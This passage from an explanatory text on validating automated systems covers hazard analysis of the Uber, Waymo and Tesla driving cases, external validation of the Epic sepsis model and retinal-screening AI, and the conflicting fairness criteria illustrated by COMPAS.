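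Hazard analysis starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes. In one version, called STPA, analysts take each control action, such as braking, and ask when it would be dangerous for the system to omit it, perform it, perform it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. For Tempe, they would have to consider the brakes staying off while a person walks into the car's path. Possible causes include misclassifying the person, mispredicting their path, the one-second delay and an operator who is looking away. All four occurred together in the crash. An analyst who examined each cause separately could have accepted it, assuming that the operator or another part of the system would prevent the accident.

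Traditional car-safety analysis deals mainly with faults such as a broken sensor or a software crash. ISO 21448, an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed, including those caused by gaps in the specification, limits on performance and foreseeable misuse. It was published in full in 2022, after a preliminary version in 2019. Developers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to make the known hazards safe and discover the unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving.

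Under this scheme, the missing case in Tempe was already known. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the software was driving, and Uber had trained them with motorised dummies that moved into the road away from crosswalks. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Uber had prepared its staff for a situation that its software design left out. More test driving would not have helped unless somebody turned the operators' experience into a requirement.

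A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, gives developers long lists of topics that their safety case must address or justify leaving out. It does not prescribe a particular technology or a pass mark. An independent assessor then checks the argument.

Uber's argument would have relied heavily on the claim that an attentive operator would catch the software's mistakes. Uber had evidence against this claim. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, even though it rarely checked the cameras inside its cars. In autumn 2017 it also cut the number of people in each car from two to one, partly to run more cars.

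The most useful question for an assessor would have been what the car does if a person crosses away from a crosswalk and the software doesn't recognise them as a person. Tests with only recognised pedestrians would have exposed the missing goal but not the lost history. An assessor who asked only about recognition errors might have tested at crosswalks, where the software expected people to cross.

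### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, and stay stopped until those signals are off. Driverless cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, were supposed to do the same. Late in 2025, some of them slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove past it while its signals were still on.

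Waymo explained the fault in its recall notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software also had features to stop the cars from holding up "priority vehicles", which included school buses. These features caused no such behaviour until the 20 August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus and drove it forward to get out of the way.

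The cars had responded to the bus, so they had detected it. Each rule was sensible by itself, but the software gave the wrong one priority when they conflicted. The fix gave priority to staying still for a school bus. STPA's question about stopping an action too soon fits this case closely, and a developer would need to ask it again after every change to the predictions.

Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September 2025, and its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the regulator opened its investigation after a media report of a single incident. NHTSA thought others had very likely occurred, since the cars were covering about two million miles a week.

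Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. techyes' *Waymo school buses probe* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents by 20 November, at least five of them after Waymo said it had issued an update. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo declined and did not explain why, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. In The Washington Times' *Waymo recalling software self driving cars amid federal probe*, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, presented the voluntary recall as part of holding high safety standards.

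The problem continued into 2026. The NTSB began investigating incidents in Austin, including one on 12 January and one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. In November, NHTSA opened a review of the recall because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. The review covers 2,895 vehicles (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026).

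Neither statement is enough to tell whether the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, whereas almost a year passed between the fix and the new review, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if they had become rarer. A lack of citations is also weaker evidence than a lack of incidents, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act on it. But the incidents after 17 November show that the update did not remove every cause. Even if a developer verifies that one conflict between rules is gone, a car may still pass a bus for other reasons.

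### Tesla's software in poor visibility

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. It relies only on cameras, and sun glare, fog and dust can partly blind them. A separate degradation detection system is supposed to detect this and warn the driver in time.

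NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The FSD software often failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In some of the crashes, it lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The investigation began in October 2024 with four crashes that Tesla had reported under a federal order. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall request. The number of vehicles covered rose from 2.4 million to 3.2 million, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*.

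Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It has also publicly described a new way of processing camera signals that it says eliminates the glare problem. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

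Like the baggage model, the detection system has a threshold, misses and false alarms. A false alarm about fog annoys the driver, while a miss leaves the driver unaware that the software can't see. In a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked for the counts of correct and incorrect detections, the threshold, and the number of training and test examples with fog, glare or dust. It also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla had until 12 August to reply.

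The letter also lists public statements, including a post by Tesla that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Elon Musk that it can operate in all conditions. A footnote on Tesla's website says drivers must actively supervise the system. NHTSA asked whether the public statements match what the software can do. Drivers who believe the broader claims have less reason to take over when visibility drops, so the warning matters more. Under ISO 21448, such overreliance would count as foreseeable misuse.

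Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would require knowing how far FSD has driven in poor visibility, but NHTSA has asked only for monthly mileage by driving mode. The count may also be too low, since Tesla said limitations in its data prevented it from identifying all crashes consistently.

### Comparing crash rates with human drivers

These investigations don't show whether automated cars are more or less dangerous than human drivers overall. There is fairly good evidence that Waymo's cars are less dangerous on the roads they have used. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers driving with no human operator up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, and 85% fewer that caused a suspected serious injury or death.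 Crashes of the second kind are rare, so the 95% confidence interval for that figure is wide, from 39% to 99%.

The researchers worked for Waymo, but outsiders can check part of the data because companies have to report many of these crashes to the government. The figures for human drivers are less certain because people don't report every minor crash to the police. The researchers adjusted for this and for differences in where the cars drove. The results apply to a few cities with mostly good weather, and show little about driving in snow or on long motorway journeys.

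The 56.7 million miles are also too few to show much about deaths. American drivers are involved in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so we would expect only 0.7 over that distance. Even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the human one. At two million miles a week, that would take about two and a half years, and the company would replace its software many times in that period.

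FSD cannot be compared in the same way, because a human driver supervises it and prevents some of its crashes. Its crash rate therefore measures the software and the driver together.

A fleet can also have a low crash rate despite the school-bus fault. None of the incidents in Waymo's recall notice led to a collision, so they would not raise its crash rate. In roughly the two months before the fix, the fleet covered perhaps 18 million miles, far too few to detect a change in the rate of serious crashes. Waymo's engineers found the fault without waiting for a collision, by counting how often cars passed stopped buses.

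## Two clinical models: a sepsis alarm and an eye-screening device

A sepsis alarm's errors are hard to count because doctors are often unsure whether a patient is developing sepsis, and researchers define its onset in different ways. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted one such alarm, the Epic Sepsis Model, before independent researchers had tested it properly. By contrast, IDx-DR, a device that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, had to pass a trial before US clinics could use it. Its developer discussed accuracy targets with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance.

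### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released its sepsis model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model turns data from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. Staff get an alert when the score reaches the threshold their hospital has set. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

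To find out whether a figure like this holds elsewhere, researchers use external validation, which means testing a model on patients from a hospital that played no part in its development. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, did this at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They went back through 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 and compared the model's scores with their own definition of sepsis, which combined official surveillance criteria with diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs. At an alert threshold of six, they got these counts:

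| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff who checked each patient once, at the first alert, would have to check eight patients to find one case. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that staff who responded to every alert, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, would need 109 evaluations to find one case.

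Doctors had noticed many of these patients without the model's help. The alarm is most useful for patients doctors overlook, but of all the patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time.

### Different definitions, patients and inputs

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figure comes from the definition of sepsis. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that billing practices vary and that clinicians miss some cases. He thought the definition had little clinical value, but didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong. If he is right, the model passed verification against Epic's definition but failed validation.

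Patients also differ between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, in which the model's performance varied by hospital. Epic had developed the model on records from three healthcare organisations, none of them Michigan Medicine.

A third possible cause is that the model uses antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so the order raises the score and the model gets credit for predicting something the doctor knew. Researchers call this label leakage. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked for it in 77,582 stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020. They took the highest score the model gave each patient up to a cut-off point, and then moved the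 cut-off earlier:

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians first ordered a related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The whole-stay result, which looks excellent, includes alerts about patients who had already met the sepsis criteria. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used for suspected sepsis) before the patient met the criteria. The last row is therefore the best guide to whether the alarm would give doctors new information, and in that row the alarm did no better than chance.

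Leakage probably explains only part of the drop, because the record also contains less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell further, by 0.15 compared with 0.09, so leakage seems to account for some of the loss and timing for much of the rest.

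The scoring method may also have contributed. Patients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours, while half of those with sepsis met the criteria within five hours. If patients without sepsis were scored over their whole stay, they had many more chances to reach a high score, which could push the AUC below 0.5. But a real alarm has the same problem, because it runs for the patient's whole stay.

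Epic disputed both studies. In 2021 it objected that Michigan had set a low threshold, which increases false alarms. That is true, but with a higher threshold the model would have missed even more cases, and its AUC would have been the same. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. It replied to Kamran and colleagues by pointing to organisations that had used the model in other workflows and published improvements in patient outcomes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*.

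This is a reasonable defence, because deaths matter more than AUC, and even a poor alarm might help by making staff think about sepsis more often. But the association at Prisma could also come from other changes in care. Kamran and colleagues mention another study that found no improvement in how quickly sepsis patients got antibiotics.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses decision trees and is trained to predict sepsis under the Sepsis-3 consensus definition, which combines suspected infection with organ dysfunction. Hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

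Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems, using scores the models produced at the time. At each site they chose the threshold at which the new version caught 60% of cases:

| Health system | AUC | Threshold | Share of flags that are right | Median warning before clinicians acted |
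|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

The new version is clearly better than the original, which had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. It also kept an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers moved the time cut-off to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The original had failed a similar test at Michigan. The researchers found no sign that the new version worked disproportionately badly for any group by age, sex, race or ethnicity.

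The thresholds vary so much that one hospital can't safely copy another's. At Michigan, Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of cases, perhaps far fewer. The 60% is also somewhat too high, because it excludes some patients. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as cases the alarm couldn't predict, its sensitivity there falls to about 42%.

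The study counted a case as sepsis only if it included a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, so a false alarm could be counted as correct, a problem that is hard to avoid. Sepsis rates did not rise when the four hospitals switched to the new version, so the effect of switching was probably small. But all four had already been using alerts from the old version, so this comparison doesn't rule out a larger effect from having alerts at all.

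Predicting Sepsis-3 may also be the wrong goal. In a survey described in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics seven hours, on average, before the Sepsis-3 onset time. Clinicians are probably quicker to suspect sepsis in a survey than on a busy ward. Still, a warning two hours before that onset would often come five hours later than clinicians would like.

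### IDx-DR's trial

IDx-DR determines whether a person with diabetes has more than mild retinopathy, which is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. It is autonomous, meaning no clinician has to interpret the photographs. If it misses a case, the disease may go unnoticed until the next eye examination, whereas hospital staff continue to care for a patient whose sepsis an alarm has missed.

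*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care practices. The developer, IDx, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the model beforehand and kept IDx from accessing the system or the results. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye operated the device after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes, and specialists graded these without seeing the device's output.

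The plan set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the device correctly clears. To succeed, the trial had to show with high statistical confidence that sensitivity was at least 75% and specificity at least 77.5%.

IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 people who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. The official results came from a statistical model specified in advance, which gave a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The specificity is slightly higher than the raw counts give because the model corrected for the researchers' recruitment of extra people with poorly controlled blood sugar, which they had done to get enough cases. The confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial is strong evidence that the true sensitivity is above 75%, but not that it is above 85%.

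Most of the cases the device missed were less serious, and it flagged 37 of the 38 people with sight-threatening disease. About 73% of its flags were correct, a much higher share than for the sepsis alarm, partly because almost a quarter of the people tested had the disease it screens for.

An almost identical version of the device had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. At that rate, the device would have missed about six of the 198 cases instead of 25. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest that the laboratory test was easier. Its graders had only the same photographs as the device, so they couldn't detect disease that was visible only in better ones. In the trial, novices took the device's photographs, and the participants were less carefully selected. The drop therefore comes partly from distribution shift and partly from a stricter reference standard.

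The device produced a result for 96.1% of the 852 people who had a reference grading. It checked each image within seconds and prompted the operator to try again if the quality was too low. About 65% of participants needed only one attempt, while 24% needed drops to widen their pupils. Another 40 people had no reference grading. Even if the device had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7% and its specificity 89.8%, and the trial would still have succeeded.

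In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine to receive FDA authorisation. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), the manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the device, now called LumineticsCore.

### Google's eye-screening model in Thai clinics

A similar model from Google had much more trouble with image quality. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses using it at 11 clinics in Thailand. The country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and nurses could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to assess a photograph. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the model could in principle give a result in ten minutes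 with more than 90% accuracy.

In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses wasted time retaking or editing photographs. The system also had to upload each image, and one nurse complained that a slow connection had allowed only ten screenings in the first two hours of the day.

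Rejecting an unclear image is sensible because a guess could miss the disease, but accuracy figures usually leave out the patients who get no reading. If a fifth of patients get no reading and the model detects 90% of cases among the rest, it finds 72% of all cases on the first visit, assuming the disease is equally common in both groups. Patients without a reading have to come back to be screened, which is hard for people who can't take time off work or don't have a car.

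Google's researchers responded by having eye specialists review the rejected images alongside the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral. This change reduced unnecessary travel and missed work (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). When the system worked, nurses could identify a positive case immediately and refer the patient sooner.

The model also did well in a larger Thai trial of 7,651 patients, in which specialists checked every image. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, but that figure combines patients with signs of disease, unreadable images or poor eyesight, so it can't show how many referrals were necessary. Google says the model has now supported more than 600,000 screenings.

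### Missed treatment, alarm fatigue and net benefit

The main harm from a missed sepsis case is delayed treatment. Each hour of delay is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). This figure doesn't apply to all 1,709 cases the original model missed at Michigan, because doctors treated many of those patients in time anyway. None of these studies counts deaths caused by the alarm's errors.

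A false alarm takes up staff time and may lead to unnecessary antibiotics. Frequent false alarms also cause alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding to alerts, including correct ones. If staff ignore half of all alerts at random, a model with 60% sensitivity is no more useful than one with 30% sensitivity whose alerts they always follow.

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests distribution shift as a possible cause, since the new disease changed the mix of patients, but adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short. Another sepsis team had already seen clinicians disengage from an alert with too many false positives. For the replacement alert, described in *Prospective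 evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016), the team set goals of 80% sensitivity and a false positive rate of about 7.2%. It then chose a threshold that would limit alarm fatigue, accepting a sensitivity of 76%.

Statisticians can express this trade-off as net benefit. Suppose that finding one case is worth w unnecessary checks. Then

net benefit = (true positives − false positives / w) / number of patients.

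Choosing w amounts to choosing a probability threshold of 1/(1 + w), which is the baggage operator's rule in another form. This table applies the formula to the Michigan counts from 2021 and compares the alarm with two simple alternatives. The results are per 1,000 hospital stays:

| Unnecessary checks that one found case is worth (w) | Follow the alarm | Check every patient | Make no extra checks |
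|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −10 | −120 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | −27 | 0 |
| 20 | 14 | 20 | 0 |

Using the alarm is the best option only if finding one case is worth between about 7 and 17 unnecessary checks. If it is worth less, the hospital should switch the alarm off, and if it is worth more, staff would do better to check everyone.

Even this is generous, because it counts every correct alert as a gain, including alerts about patients whom doctors were already treating. If only the 183 patients who got antibiotics late count, catching each one must be worth at least 37 unnecessary checks for the alarm to be better than no alarm. Catching one might justify 37 quick looks at a chart, but it probably wouldn't justify 37 full sets of blood tests and courses of antibiotics.

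The balance of benefits and harms is more favourable for IDx-DR. An eye specialist examines everyone it flags, so a false positive means an extra visit but is unlikely to lead to unnecessary treatment. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend, so for many of them the alternative to IDx-DR is no examination.

### Device recalls and FDA rules

A 2016 US law exempted electronic health records and many tools that help doctors make decisions from federal review, KFF Health News reports. This helps explain how a sepsis model could reach hundreds of hospitals without a trial. In 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly and treated software that raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as a medical device.

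FDA review does not necessarily involve a trial either. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but does not require prospective testing on people. IDx-DR went through a different process for new kinds of device.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues looked up recalls for 950 AI devices in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Devices whose FDA summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

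The association is plausible, but it doesn't establish that a trial would have prevented these recalls. A company may have done tests that the public summary omits. Most of the recalls (109) involved diagnostic or measurement errors, but 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which a test of the model's accuracy might not reveal. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors push these companies to launch too early, but the companies may also have more devices in use and so more chances to discover a fault.

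The FDA also lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" that lists the changes it expects to make to a model, how it will test each one, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency finalised its guidance on these plans at the end of 2024, and TechTarget notes that the recommendations are not binding. Bigger changes may still need a new trial. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes one that the makers of IDx-DR ran in 2023 for a version that uses a cheaper handheld camera and takes only one image per eye.

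In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers report a model's performance separately by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. IDx-DR's trial had already done this and found no significant effect of race or ethnicity on the device's error rates. However, the analysis included only people with both a reference grading and a result from the device. Black participants made up 28% of this group but 47% of the 73 people left out. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference in race between the two groups, but on a simple comparison of the counts, chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap. Because 40 of the 73 had no reference grading, it is unclear whether the device itself failed to produce a result more often for Black patients than for others.

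## COMPAS: when fairness criteria conflict

COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, did much worse than IDx-DR when error rates were compared by race. In 2016 ProPublica, a US non-profit news organisation, reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend almost twice as often as white defendants. The vendor replied that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups. Both calculations were correct, but they used different definitions of fairness, and no realistic score could have satisfied both definitions.

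### The score and its use in court

Northpointe, since renamed equivant, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). It rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, of violent reoffending and of failing to appear in court. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. According to ProPublica, the scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records, and the company keeps its exact calculations secret. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objects that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. Race is not an input. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine* that attempts to reconstruct the formula suggest a fairly simple weighted sum.

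US courts use scores like this in bail, sentencing and parole decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that bail hearings last two to five minutes and that most courts now use some kind of risk tool. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider a COMPAS score at sentencing but could not treat it as the deciding factor.

COMPAS is not very accurate. In ProPublica's data, its risk categories ranked about 64% of pairs of defendants correctly (an AUC of about 0.64), roughly the same as the original Epic sepsis model at Michigan. Northpointe's own study found 68%. These results are typical of the field. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73.

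### Broward County

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a check of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong. ProPublica calculated error rates for the 7,214 people with at least two years of follow-up.

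A person counted as reoffending if they had a new arrest within two years. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date didn't count. The journalists treated any medium or high score as a flag, which gave these counts:

| | Black, flagged | Black, not flagged | White, flagged | White, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 1,369 | 532 | 505 | 461 |
| No new arrest | 805 | 990 | 349 | 1,139 |

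Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had given a low score to 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants.

Northpointe responded by using the same table to compare how often the people COMPAS flagged were arrested again. The rate was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white ones, so a judge who saw a medium or high score had about equal reason for concern in either case. Black defendants who did not reoffend were still three times as likely as white ones to be flagged when only high scores counted, which is the cutoff some critics thought ProPublica should have used. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a gap in error rates across the whole range of cutoffs.

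### Definitions of fairness

Let G be a person's group and S their score. Let F = 1 if the model flags them and Y = 1 if they go on to reoffend. The main criteria are then:

- Demographic parity: the model flags the same share of each group, so P(F = 1 | G) is equal. COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white ones.
- Equal error rates: the false positive rate P(F = 1 | Y = 0, G) and the false negative rate P(F = 0 | Y = 1, G) are both equal. COMPAS fails on both.
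- Predictive parity: a flag is right equally often, so P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G) is equal. COMPAS comes close, with 63% and 59%.
- Calibration within groups: people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, so P(Y = 1 | S = s, G) is equal for every score s. In a stricter version, the rate must also match the probability that the score expresses. Chouldechova found that COMPAS approximately meets the looser version.
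- Individual fairness: similar people get similar scores. In symbols, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′), where f is the model and d measures how much two people differ in ways that matter for the decision.

Demographic parity makes most sense where groups are legally expected to succeed at similar rates, as in hiring. US regulators use a rough version there, called the four-fifths rule. Chouldechova considers demographic parity hard to justify for predicting reoffending, because it would require flagging the same share of each group even if the groups reoffended at very different rates.

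Calibration and predictive parity sound alike, but a score can satisfy the first without the second. Two groups might reoffend at the same rate at every score, but if one group's flagged members mostly score 9 and the other's mostly score 5, the first group's flags will be right more often. Calibration is also easier to satisfy than it looks. If half the people in a neighbourhood have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk, a developer who ignores everything except the address can give them all a calibrated score of 30%, which leaves the low-risk half much worse off.

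Individual fairness would rule this out, but only once somebody has chosen the similarity metric d. That means deciding, for example, whether two people with the same number of past arrests are similar if one of them lives where the police stop people every day. Deciding that already settles much of the argument about what is fair.

### Chouldechova's identity

The conflict between predictive parity and equal error rates comes from simple counting. Take N people with base rate p, of whom pN will reoffend. The model correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. If a share PPV of all flags are right (the positive predictive value), there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every right one, so the number of wrong flags is pN(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

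FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates are 50% and 30%.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

The false positive rates differ even though both groups have been treated the same way. The first group has more people who reoffend, so it gets more flags, and its wrong flags are divided by a smaller number of people who don't. A developer could raise the second group's false positive rate to 30% while keeping the FNR at 30%, but then 210 of its 420 flags would be wrong, and its PPV would fall to 50%.

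In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. If COMPAS had the same PPV and FNR for both groups (61% and 37%, its figures for all defendants), then by the identity its false positive rates would be about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. That gap is 16 percentage points, compared with the actual 21. Most of the gap ProPublica found therefore follows from the difference in base rates, given that flags are about equally reliable for both groups.

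### Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem

Dropping the cutoff and using the scores directly doesn't remove the conflict, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: strict calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups for people who will reoffend, and the same average score in both groups for people who won't. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

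To prove this, let y be the average score of people who will reoffend and x the average score of people who won't. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, or x(1 − p) = p(1 − y). If y is below 1, this gives p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). The other two conditions make x and y the same for both groups, so p must be the same too. If y equals 1, then x is 0, and the score is never wrong. For example, if y is 0.7, x must be 0.30 in a group with a 50% base rate but only about 0.13 in a group with a 30% base rate.

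Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much, since a score that nearly meets all three must predict almost perfectly or apply to groups with nearly equal base rates. The theorem also covers any method of assigning risk, so a judge who estimates probabilities by intuition faces the same conflict.

### What to do about the conflict

Some people would choose the criterion by the harm each error does. Suppose a judge adds 180 days to the sentence of everyone the score flags as medium or high risk. Chouldechova shows that among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average sentences would then differ by 180 days times the gap in false positive rates. With Broward's figures, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 39 days more on average than white defendants who would not. This is a good reason to care about false positives when a flag means jail. If a flag instead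 leads to drug treatment or job training, the people who lose out are those who would reoffend but score low, and in Broward these were disproportionately white.

But error rates also depend on who ends up in the data. If the Broward police had arrested another 1,000 Black people who all scored low and never reoffended, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 45% to 29%. COMPAS would have looked much fairer, although nobody already in the data would have been better off and 1,000 harmless people would have been jailed.

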